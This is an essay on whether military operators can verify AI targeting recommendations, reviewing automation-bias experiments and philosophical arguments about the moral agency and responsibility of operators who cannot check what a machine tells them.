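In some experiments, military participants could see the evidence on the screen. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner in a shelter, protecting colleagues 500 metres away. In each of 12 video clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared, and the trainee could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking. The trainees' orders required them to positively identify hostile intent before shooting. The stranger aimed a rifle at the gunner's colleagues in some clips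 and carried a camera or a phone in others.

The experimenters laid boxes and labels, some correct and some wrong, over some clips to imitate software that recognises objects. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to whether the trainees shot when they should have. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight. With 81 people making 12 decisions each, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it was unlikely to miss one as large as that of the 1992 checklist.

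The correct labels didn't help either, which isn't very surprising, since a label saying "rifle" adds little for someone who can see the rifle. Software is most useful where it detects things the operator can't see as well, such as an aircraft beyond the horizon, but then she usually can't check its output by looking. Searching is the main exception. If software searches forty hours of drone footage and finds the ten seconds when a truck appears, the analyst can check by watching those ten seconds.

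Two larger studies used pictures of aircraft. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, after which they could change their answer. The experimenters told participants that the adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

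Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. In rounds with AI advice, the rate was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the rates include changes that followed both good and bad advice, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes.

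The study's practice scores matter more for verification. With no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right. Guessing would have given 2.5, since each aircraft was either friendly or hostile. Most participants could hardly interpret the evidence in front of them. Someone whose own answers are no better than guesses loses nothing on average by taking advice, even bad advice.

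### Cadets and the public

In 2025, Horowitz and Kahn ran the same test with Laura Samotin on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice and counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to confirm the answer. In the harder rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice.

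When the AI's advice was wrong in one of these easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets' figure comes from only 20 mistakes, so its margin of error runs from about 4% to 12%. (The paper also gives two sets of rates for how often people changed their answers at all, one about twice the other, and doesn't explain the difference. The counts of wrong advice followed don't have this problem.)

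The true gap between cadets and the public may be wider. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right; it matched everyone else's answer. If first answers were right about as often as during practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. This estimate is rough because the real rounds had time limits and practice didn't.

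Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. The practice scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the cadets were better at telling the aircraft apart and so better able to see that the advice was wrong. In the statistical model, practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets had also volunteered for a few bonus points in a course, and they took the test three years after the public did. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the earlier study's assumption that ordinary adults would do this task much as junior military personnel do.

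Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed human judgment. In the West Point study, aversion was apparently far more common than bias, occurring in about 45% of the easier rounds in both groups.

That figure seems too high to count only rejections. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so if people had rejected its correct advice in 45% of all rounds, they would have turned down around nine in ten of its correct recommendations. But cadets who identify 77% of aircraft correctly would have agreed with most of those recommendations before hearing them. The count seems to include everyone who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate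 distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The finding on wrong advice doesn't have this weakness, because a person who abandons a right answer for a wrong one has been misled.

### When nobody could check the advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants could no longer see the evidence when they received advice. In the first study, 135 people played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could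 kill children.

Participants didn't know that the robot's opinions were random, although it told them that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58% of the time and the decision to kill slightly more often. Their first answers were right in 72% of trials, but after the robot disagreed, they were right in only 54%. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

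Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. It was certainly harmful, but it fits neither form of automation bias well. Participants could not look at the symbol again and never learned whether earlier answers had been right, so they couldn't have discovered that the robot was guessing. They had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. Somebody who remembers correctly 72% of the time should switch to the robot's answer if she thinks it is right more often than that, and many participants rated the robot as quite intelligent. They had no good grounds for rating it either high or low.

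Their memories still had some influence. If participants had switched regardless of whether their first answer was right, about 46% of their final answers would have been correct when the robot disagreed. The actual figure was higher because they switched more often when their first answer was wrong. Those who kept their first answer had also been more confident in it, with an average certainty of 66 out of 100, against 49 for those who switched. So people who could not check relied on their own uncertainty instead, which helped them a little.

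The largest recent study of military personnel seems to point the other way. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, but that more detailed information closed the gap. He found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars who assume, without evidence,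 that people will rubber-stamp whatever an AI recommends.

He is right that they needed evidence, and these participants are closer to real operators than anyone in the other studies. But the experiments compared how often people approved strikes from two sources, not whether they approved the right ones. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine that is better than the alternative. If participants had no evidence that the system was better than an intelligence officer, their caution may have been sensible. The comparison also doesn't rule out rubber-stamping, because a person who approved nearly every strike, regardless of who proposed it, would show no preference for the machine but would still be a poor safeguard.

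The descriptions of the study mention no second source that participants could consult. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, each scenario in the second experiment included three points of source data. This gave participants more than a label, but the data still came through the system, and the comment doesn't say whether it could have exposed a false target. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. Another commenter wondered whether people behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. Pace could also matter, since a person who weighs a single strike carefully in an experiment may hurry through the two-hundredth of a long shift.

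### What scepticism can and can't do

The experiments suggest that people often use evidence when it is plain and they know how to read it, and otherwise rely on the adviser. The Australian trainees ignored wrong labels on things they could see, while Holbrook's participants deferred to the adviser when they had only a fading memory to go on. But the studies used different people, tasks and kinds of advice, so the pattern could have other causes. The pilots of 1992 don't fit it. They had the instruments and the training, and most of them still shut down the wrong engine, so having access to evidence evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use it.

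A direct test would give the same people the same task, with the evidence sometimes available and sometimes hidden. Horowitz and Kahn came close by hiding one of the identifying features in their harder rounds. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in those rounds. The rise was small, but they could barely identify the aircraft with every feature visible, so hiding one didn't take much away from them. Nobody has published a comparable test on experienced air-defence crews, who would lose more when a feature was hidden.

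Even such a test couldn't determine whether an operator who can't check the advice should defer to it, because that depends on how often the machine is right in the conditions where she uses it. In these experiments about half of the advice was wrong, so deferring often led to errors. Deferring to a fielded system that is nearly always right could be good judgment.

In signal detection terms, automation bias and algorithm aversion both mean that a person has set her cutoff for accepting a system's advice in the wrong place, which training can correct. An operator who can't verify the advice has a sensitivity of zero, so moving her cutoff doesn't help her tell correct advice from incorrect.

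Suppose the operator has been refusing 50 of every 1,000 recommended targets at random, and that 100 of the 1,000 are wrong. She then takes a course on automation bias, becomes more suspicious, and refuses 300, still at random. On average, she now approves 25 fewer wrong targets and 225 fewer right ones, so the error rate among her approvals stays at 10%.

Preventing 25 wrong strikes matters a great deal to the people in those buildings. But the operator prevented them only by approving fewer strikes, and her commander could have done the same by removing 250 targets at random before she saw the list.

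## Whether an operator who cannot verify is a moral agent

An operator who refuses targets at random adds no more than a lottery would, but armed forces still treat her approval as a person's decision, for which others may praise or blame her. Hew argues that a badly designed command system can stop an operator from being a moral agent. He uses "moral agent" to mean someone worthy of praise or blame for an action, a usage he adopts from other philosophers without claiming that it is correct.

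Suppose an officer in a coastal control room has orders to fire on any aircraft that the system labels hostile if it comes within five miles. Her screen shows a hostile symbol approaching, and she has one minute. The aircraft is really an airliner with 150 people aboard. The sky is clear, and if she looks out of the window with the binoculars in the room, she will see the cabin windows and the airline's name. Now suppose everything else is the same but a steel shutter covers the window, so she can't find out that the label is wrong.

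Most people would blame the operator if she fires without looking while the shutter is open. It is less clear whether she is to blame if she fires while it is closed. She might have an excuse or, if Hew is right, not be a moral agent in this matter at all.

### Hew's argument

Hew starts from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules and passes out symbols that, unknown to him, are good answers. The people outside think he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. A computer running a program also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself give a computer any understanding.

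Hew puts a commander in Searle's place. The Chinese characters become the symbols on a tactical display, and the slot for answers becomes the control panel. His argument then has five steps:

1. The man in the room, in so far as he works like a computer, lacks a mind.
2. A commander who handles the symbols on her display purely by rule, such as "if this shape enters the circle, fire", is doing what the man in the room does.
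3. She therefore also lacks a mind.
4. Being a moral agent requires at least having a mind.
5. She is therefore not a moral agent.

Hew adds that anyone who calls the man in the room a moral agent should say the same of mousetraps, thermostats and the valves in toilet tanks, which also turn inputs into outputs without thinking. He thinks that a commander who has memorised the rules is not a moral agent either, and that this applies even more strongly to one who follows them out of habit. So his first requirement for a commander to be a moral agent, which I will call the meaning condition, is that the commander handles information by what it means.

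His other requirement, the checking condition, is that a commander who works from symbols must be able to check that they are true, and that the symbols she sends out, such as an order to fire, truthfully represent what will happen. Hew acknowledges that he doesn't deduce this from Searle. The man in the Chinese Room can't read the symbols, whereas a commander who fails the checking condition understands them but can't check whether they are true. Hew's reason for the condition is that the truth of a display depends on the sensors and how the crew uses them. If the designers give the commander no means of checking the sensors, they have prevented her from being a moral agent.

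Failing either condition is grounds for denying that someone is a moral agent, but meeting both doesn't prove that she is one. Hew thinks this reflects a gap in ethics, which has "ways to deny moral agency, but not to affirm it".

The officer behind the shutter meets the meaning condition because she knows that "hostile" means an aircraft coming to attack, and that her missile will kill whoever is aboard. She does not meet the checking condition, but Searle's thought experiment doesn't support that half of Hew's argument.

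### What the man in the room lacks

Philosophers have disputed Searle's argument ever since he published it, but the most common objections do little damage to Hew's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes two of them. According to the "systems reply", the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the larger system of man, rules and notes does. According to the "virtual mind reply", running the program creates a new mind, distinct from the man's. Proponents of both replies concede that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, which is all Hew's argument requires. The systems reply also wouldn't help a commander, because a crew may collectively have the facts that show an aircraft is harmless while the person who turns the firing key doesn't know them. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had the aircraft's correct altitude.

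Searle's own description of the man is a bigger problem for Hew. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but he has a mind. He understands the English rules as well as any native speaker, and Searle uses him as an example of something that "really does have intentionality", meaning that he has thoughts about things. The philosopher Margaret Boden also pointed out that the man is a conscious agent, unlike the processor in a computer. So Hew claims more in his first step than Searle did. The comparison with a mousetrap also fails, because the man can wonder what the symbols are for and can refuse to pass out the next one.

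A weaker version of the argument survives this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Chinese room is inside a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while the man in the room follows his rules. He isn't guilty of homicide, because he is not the agent committing those acts. He is still an agent who chose to follow the rules, but he had no idea that he was killing anyone. Hew's conclusion seems right for a commander in that position. The officer behind the shutter, however, knows that she is firing a missile at an aircraft with people in it, and lacks only one important fact about who they are.

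Hew admits that the idea of commanders handling information mindlessly "seemed unreasonable at first glance". He came to think it could happen briefly and by accident, as when someone on the Vincennes apparently typed in a track number without asking which aircraft it stood for. Such a lapse is believable, but a person who loses the meaning of one number for a few seconds is still a moral agent, and we would ordinarily say that she made a mistake.

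Acting from habit does not remove moral agency either, contrary to Hew. A driver who runs a red light because he always drives that road without thinking is acting mindlessly in Hew's sense, but we still blame him because he could have paid attention. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" also knew what he was accepting.

Searle considered another objection, the "robot reply", which holds that a computer's symbols would be connected to real things if it had a camera and a body. He answered that the camera's signals would reach the man in the room only as more symbols that he can't read. Now suppose that the shutter stays closed and engineers mount a camera on the roof, with separate software that prints "airliner, 90%" beside the hostile label. Searle's man would gain nothing from this, because if Searle is right, more symbols can't supply the meaning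 he lacks. The officer would gain a good deal, because she lacks evidence, and the new label gives her some that she can read and that comes from a different sensor. The checking condition therefore needs its own argument.

### Compulsion and ignorance

Hew draws support from ancient philosophy, though he doesn't claim it as an authority. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that an act is not voluntary if done under compulsion or because of ignorance.

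Aristotle calls an act compulsory when its "moving principle" is outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries him somewhere. Hew reads the rulebook in the Chinese Room as such an outside principle. The man in the room contributed nothing to the rules, so the rules, not the man, explain what comes out of the room.

Calling the officer compelled seems strained. Aristotle also discusses a man whom a tyrant orders to do something base while holding his family hostage, and sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. He calls such acts mixed, but more like voluntary ones, because the person moves his own limbs and could refrain. The officer wrote neither her orders nor the software, but she turns the key. Someone else's rulebook is more like the tyrant's order than like a wind that carries a person away, and it usually leaves her more freedom than the tyrant would.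 She would be compelled if the missile launched whatever she did.

Ignorance fits much better. Aristotle excuses people who don't know the particular circumstances of what they are doing, but not people who don't know right from wrong. One of his examples is Merope, a queen in Greek legend who mistook her son for an enemy. Another is a man who gives someone a drink to save his life but kills him. An officer who mistakes an airliner for an attacker, and has no way to tell the difference, is in a similar position.

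Ignorance is no excuse if it is the person's own fault. Aristotle notes that lawmakers doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober and his drunkenness caused his ignorance. They also punished ignorance that came from carelessness, on the assumption that the person could have taken care. Hew adopts this reasoning. A commander who has the means to validate her sensors and doesn't use them has, in his words, made "a positive choice to be 'ignorant'", and is accountable for it.

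So a good deal depends on who closed the shutter. The officer's ignorance is her own doing if she pulled it down that morning to keep the sun off her screen and could have raised it in two seconds, but not if an engineer welded it shut before she was posted there. Some cases fall in between, such as a shutter she could have had removed by filling in a form.

The welded shutter might take away the operator's agency or only give her an excuse, and Aristotle seems to count against Hew on this question. He says that people who act from ignorance of the circumstances receive pardon and sometimes pity, and we pardon only agents. He also says that an act done from such ignorance is not voluntary, but is involuntary only if the person regrets it on learning what he has done. This distinction makes sense only if the person was an agent when he acted.

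This disagreement is partly about words. Hew defines a moral agent as someone who deserves praise or blame for an action, so an officer with a full excuse is not a moral agent for that action. If that is all he means, he and Aristotle nearly agree. But the steps in his argument about lacking a mind, and his comparison with mousetraps, suggest he means something stronger.

An officer with an excuse is still a moral agent, so she has duties after the airliner falls. She must report truthfully what happened, including that the shutter was closed, and decide whether she is willing to return to her post. Her excuse also covers only what she didn't know. If her orders required a radio warning and she skipped it, or if she knew the wreckage would land on a town, she is to blame for that even if she couldn't see the sky. She couldn't be blamed for either if she were not a moral agent.

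Praise leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose the aircraft is a bomber and she shoots it down with the shutter closed. She deserves some credit, perhaps for staying calm and acting in time, but none for recognising the bomber, because she didn't recognise it. This suggests that her responsibility has parts, and that closing the shutter removes her responsibility for identifying the aircraft.

### Relying on other people's word

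A simpler problem with the checking condition is that everyone acts on reports they can't check. A surgeon giving a patient blood relies on the bag's label for the blood type. A general two hundred years ago moved his army because a scout wrote that the enemy had left a bridge unguarded. If moral agency required people to be able to verify such things themselves, hardly any commander in history would have been a moral agent.

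Suppose the officer's shutter is closed but a colleague in the next room has a window. He calls out that the aircraft is a bomber, and she fires. She couldn't check his report in the minute she had, but it would be odd to conclude that she was no longer a moral agent. The colleague differs from the software. She can ask him how clearly he can see the aircraft, he might mention the cabin windows without being asked, and he has to answer for what he tells her. These are good reasons to prefer his report, but they affect how well founded her trust is, not whether she is a moral agent.

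Jovchevski and colleagues are critical of people who defer to machines, but like Fok and Weld, they accept that it can be rational to defer to a machine that is reliably and clearly better than people at a task people can't verify.

Hew can answer the objection because he asks only that the commander be able to validate the sensor, a much more modest demand that roughly means having good grounds for trusting her source. But most commanders learn from a technician that a radar works, so they usually take the validation itself on trust. That seems acceptable as long as the technician has actually tested the radar.

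But the modest demand may then be too weak. Suppose the engineers left the shutter closed and cut a new window facing the radar mast, so that the officer could see the antenna turning and read the maintenance log and field-trial certificates on the wall beside the window. She could then validate the sensor as Hew requires, but she would still shoot down the airliner.

A stale record is a worse case, because every sensor may be working correctly. At Minab, a commander who saw no warning about the record's age could have validated every machine and still approved a strike on a school. Testing the machines would have taught him nothing about the school, so it would be strange if the tests had made him a moral agent with respect to the school.

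Hew does call the sensor check "possibly insufficient", and his general requirement that a commander be able to ascertain the truth of the display is stronger. But if he means that she must be able to establish each report herself, the condition rules out ordinary trust in other people. If he means only the sensor check, an officer looking at a radar mast would meet the condition.

A more workable standard would let a person rely on others' checks if she has good reason to believe that someone has looked for the kind of error that matters. The surgeon meets it because laboratories test blood for the mismatch that would kill the patient. To meet it, someone who approved the Minab target would have needed reason to think that a reviewer had looked for a change in the building's use, not just that several people had reviewed the file.

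### Distance from the people who die

Hew compares his commander with the "cubicle warriors" of Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est, who argued in 2010 that nobody can reasonably hold the remote operators of armed robots responsible for their decisions. They gave two reasons. The first, which is close to Hew's checking condition, is that the screen gives operators an overly clean picture. Operators don't know what information went into it or what the system discarded, and they can't double-check it. The second is that fighting through a screen teaches operators to see the enemy as less than human, until killing no longer troubles them. As an extreme case, Royakkers and van Est imagined a designer who lets operators believe they are playing a computer game while they kill real people.

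The game would be a complete excuse, and it is the clearest military counterpart to the man inside the robot. Numbness is a much weaker excuse. Suppose the shutter is open and the officer sees the airliner, but fires because the people in it no longer seem real to her. She knows everything she needs to know, and her indifference makes the killing worse, though whoever trained it into her may share the blame. Hew agrees with Royakkers and van Est only about operators who work solely from symbols whose meaning they no longer grasp. His argument would not cover a drone crew watching clear live video, however numb they had become.

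Cummings describes a similar effect, which she calls a moral buffer, in which an interface can let people distance themselves from their actions and treat the machine as the one that decided. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment is futile. Its designers meant it as a consultation tool, but doctors who rely on it can tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off life support. Cummings claims that people can feel less responsible in this way, but she doesn't conclude that they have stopped being responsible. She describes the commanders who use weapon interfaces as decision makers with authority, not subordinates following orders.

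Cummings's evidence includes Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give a man what they believed were electric shocks. By her account, 35% refused when the man was out of sight in the next room and 70% when they could see him. The 70% comes from a version in which participants had to hold the man's hand on a metal plate. When he was only in the same room, 60% refused. Cummings suggests that a screen a thousand miles from the target has the same effect as the wall between the participants and the man.

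If so, the window in the control room shows the officer whether the aircraft is an airliner and also brings her closer to the people in it. Either effect can occur without the other. If the window were frosted glass, she might see a bright shape moving across the sky without being able to tell what it was. Milgram's results suggest that she would hesitate more, but she would have no better evidence, so she would be slower to fire on bombers as well as airliners. If the shutter were closed and a pilot flying alongside read her the airline's name over the radio, she would have the evidence without the closeness. She needs evidence such as the radio call to verify the label, and a design that only makes the target feel more real would not provide it.

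Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, examines how people who fight alongside autonomous weapons might become morally enmeshed with them instead of distanced. An officer in that state might feel guilty about a label she could never have tested. Her guilt would be a poor guide to what she was responsible for, and so would an absence of guilt.

### Knowing that the shutter is closed

Merope had no idea that the man in front of her might be her son. The officer behind the shutter doesn't know whether the aircraft is an airliner, but she knows that she can't see it and that labels are sometimes wrong. Because she knows there is a risk, she can be responsible for how she weighs it.

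Suppose an officer can't check whether an aircraft labeled hostile is really an attacker. She knows that 2% of the hostile labels in her sector turn out to be airliners with 150 people aboard, and that a real attacker would kill 50 people on the coast on average. The expected death toll is then 3 if she fires and 49 if she holds fire. If she fires and the aircraft was an airliner, her decision was defensible even though the outcome was terrible. If 40% of the labels were airliners instead, the expected toll would be 60 from firing and 30 from holding fire. She would know no more about this particular aircraft than before, but firing would be very hard to defend. The law of war doesn't reduce to such a calculation, and in practice she would rarely have the figures. But the example shows that an officer who can't check the label still has a real decision to make, which she can make well or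 badly.

If nobody can tell her how often the labels are wrong, that is a reason to hold fire when waiting would do little harm. It is a weaker reason when an attack may be seconds away. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on command and military AI, argues that every option available to leaders leads to harm that leaves some moral residue. Those who hold back to avoid guilt may be accepting harm that they could have prevented. This is a fair objection to the view that an officer in doubt should always refuse, but it applies much less to a planned strike on a building, where she can usually wait for a new photograph.

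It also matters when she found out. Aristotle blames the drunk man for a choice that he made earlier, when he was sober. If the officer has known for six months that the shutter was welded and never complained, some of her ignorance on the day is her own doing. A conscript who had no say has a better excuse than the commander who inspected the room and accepted it. (Whether the engineers and commanders must answer for what her excuse leaves over is a separate question.)

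An officer has the best excuse when she reasonably but wrongly believes that someone else is checking. Suppose she has been told that a lookout on the roof compares every hostile label with what he sees, but the post has been empty for a year. She has no reason to weigh the risk of an unchecked label, because she doesn't know that the label is unchecked. The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records may have been in a similar position, depending on how good their reasons were.

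### Judgement that nobody exercises

Even if the officer behind the shutter is a moral agent, her approval may not serve the purpose armed forces want it to serve. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the purpose of keeping a person in the loop is to ensure that someone weighs the reasons for and against killing these particular people, out of respect for them. An operator who follows the machine against the evidence relies instead on the general reason that the system has usually been right, which they consider an inadequate justification when lives are at stake.

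Their criticism applies to operators who had evidence that the machine was wrong, and the officer behind the shutter has none. But like those operators, she can justify identifying the aircraft as she does only by saying that the system is usually right. That isn't her fault, and she can still judge whether the rules permit the shot and whether to wait. She is therefore a moral agent, but her presence gives the passengers very little protection.

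Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deferring against one's own judgement can make an action less autonomous. In their example, a radiologist notices two well-known warning signs of cancer, a growth with irregular edges on a scan and a history of smoking. He concludes that the growth needs follow-up, but discharges the patient because the software calls it benign. By this standard, an officer who looks through the open window, sees an airliner and fires because the screen says "hostile" acts less autonomously than she would behind the shutter, where her action fits what she believes. Yet she is far more to blame at the open window. This is awkward for Hew, whose definition doesn't allow a person's control over her action to fall while her blame rises.

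In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, use Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to judge what is right in particular circumstances, which people acquire by practice. They argue that commanders who keep deferring to software could lose this ability over time, even if the software's advice is better than their own judgement would have been. After a thousand shifts with the shutter closed, the officer might not think to look when someone opens it. But Ringquist and Thompson offer no measurements of commanders' judgement, and they decline to say whether Israel's use of AI in Gaza had this effect.

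They are also stricter than Hew about responsibility. Because nobody can hold a computer accountable, they think the commander always remains responsible. In support, they quote Aristotle's remark that "it is absurd to make external circumstances responsible and not oneself". In context, Aristotle is discussing people who blame pleasant things for tempting them. His remark applies to an officer who accepts every label because that is easier than looking, but it has little to do with one who cannot look because somebody else welded the shutter closed.

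*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues against valuing human judgement too highly, on the grounds that biases, negative emotions and physical limits profoundly distort people's decisions in combat, and that critics of autonomous weapons haven't shown otherwise. An officer at an open window may be tired or frightened, and see a bomber because she expects one. If the system on its own made fewer mistakes than she does with the window, opening the shutter to preserve her moral agency would lead to more deaths.

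This is a serious objection to Hew, who wants designers to protect commanders' agency on moral grounds but doesn't say how many extra errors that would justify. If the choice were really between more agency and fewer dead passengers, it is hard to see why passengers should die to preserve a commander's agency. But somebody has to verify the record that shows the system to be better, and if every control room on the coast keeps its shutter closed, nobody there will be able to check it.

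## Who answers for an error the operator could not detect

Suppose the officer behind the welded shutter fires at a hostile symbol, and 150 people on an airliner die. If she had no way of knowing the symbol was wrong, she may have a full excuse. But other people wrote the software, bought it, welded the shutter and gave her one minute to decide, and her excuse doesn't cover them. It is hard to say how responsible each of them is, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

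Legal philosophers commonly distinguish four kinds of responsibility. The officer has role responsibility for identifying aircraft, because her orders give her that job. Her causal responsibility is how much her action contributed to the deaths. Her moral responsibility is the blame she deserves, and her legal liability is what a court or a disciplinary board can impose on her. A person often has some of these without the others. The captain of the Vincennes had the job of deciding whether to fire and turned the key himself, but no one aboard was punished. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian passengers, without admitting liability.

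*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* describes people who have a duty but lack the authority to carry it out. The law may hold such a person fully liable for a disaster she did very little to cause.

### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on causal responsibility. Their measure is

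H(X|Y) / H(X),

where X is the operator's action and Y is the machine's output. H stands for entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. An event that happens 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because an observer would usually guess right. H(X) is therefore the difficulty of predicting what the operator will do, and H(X|Y) is the difficulty that remains once the observer has seen the machine's output. An operator who always follows the machine scores 0, and one whose actions bear no relation to its output scores 1.

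Suppose that half of all aircraft raise an alert, and that an officer approves 90% of the alerts and never fires without one. She then fires at 45% of aircraft. To an observer who can't see the alerts, her decisions are almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, with an uncertainty of 0.993 bits. An observer who can see them knows she won't fire without an alert and can predict her decision 90% of the time when there is one. This observer's uncertainty averages 0.235 bits. Dividing that by 0.993 gives the officer a score of about 0.24.

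Suppose 10% of the alerts are false. One officer can see the aircraft through an open window and refuses only the false alerts. Another, whose window is shuttered, rolls a ten-sided die for each alert and refuses when it lands on 1. Both score 0.24, although the first never fires on a false alert and a tenth of the second's approvals are wrong. An officer who ignored the alerts and tossed a coin for each aircraft would score 1, the maximum.

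Douer and Meyer set out to measure influence, and an officer who decides by tossing a coin does determine who dies. Their predictions from the formula also assume an operator who makes the best use of what she knows. If she has no evidence of her own, she can do no better than follow a reliable machine every time, so her predicted share is 0, which seems right. The problem arises when someone calculates the score from an operator's logs. A headquarters that wanted to prove its operators had real influence could raise their scores by telling them to refuse more often, with or without grounds.

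The predicted and measured scores are more useful together. An officer with a clear view from the window has a high predicted share. If she still approves every alert, her measured share is 0, and the gap suggests she failed to check. Behind the shutter, both scores are 0 because she cannot check. An inquiry could draw this distinction only if it knew how good her view was, and most systems' logs wouldn't show that.

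An older measure described in the same paper scores a person's responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her own choice made the difference. Suppose six reviewers must all approve a strike, and each accepts the label in the database. Any one of them could have stopped the strike by refusing, so N is 0 and each scores 1. By Douer and Meyer's measure each scores 0, because all six followed the label. The results are consistent because the older measure concerns whether a person could have stopped the strike, and the newer one whether she added anything to the machine's output. Neither takes into account whether she had a reason to refuse.

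Their measure is also an average over many cases, while an inquiry usually concerns one. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore developed three measures of responsibility for past events, two of them for a single interaction. They found that a person's share of responsibility for a past event depends on the system's design and reliability, her role and authority, and chance.

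### Two experiments with rectangles

To test their predictions, Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. In each trial, the students saw a rectangle and accepted or rejected the item it represented. Rectangles for defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A small square on the screen turned red or green to show a classification system's output for the same item. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one for rejecting a good one. Half of the students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart (a sensitivity, or d′, of 1), and half had easier ones (2.3). Every student did 100 trials with a weak classification system and 100 with a strong one, and the first 50 trials with each were practice.

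| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible joint d′ | Joint d′ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The formula ranked the four situations correctly, but students with the hard rectangles and the strong machine contributed almost four times as much as they should have. They overrated their own eyesight, so their joint sensitivity with the machine was 2.0, lower than the 2.3 the machine achieved alone. A person can therefore score high on responsibility while making decisions worse, even when looking at real evidence and trying hard.

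The second experiment bears more directly on who should answer for an operator's errors. Thirty students, all with the hard rectangles, used two machines with the same sensitivity of 2.3 but different thresholds. One threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other caught 99.6% of the defects but also flagged 65% of the good items, so a red light was right only about half the time. The predicted share of the sorting that fell to the students rose from 12% with the first machine to 73% with the second, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. Whoever set the threshold had changed that share, though both machines were equally good at telling the items apart. An arms maker afraid of missing an attacker might choose a threshold like the second. The operator would then have to weed out the false alarms, which she can do only with evidence of her own.

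Students' ratings of their own contribution had a correlation of 0.94 with their measured shares across the six conditions. They judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves, and thought that person less responsible when the machine was more accurate. But sorting rectangles is very different from killing people, and people who read about a destroyed airliner may be much less forgiving than students who have just used the machine. The students could also see a rectangle in every trial, so neither experiment covers an operator with nothing to look at.

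### When the nearest person takes the blame

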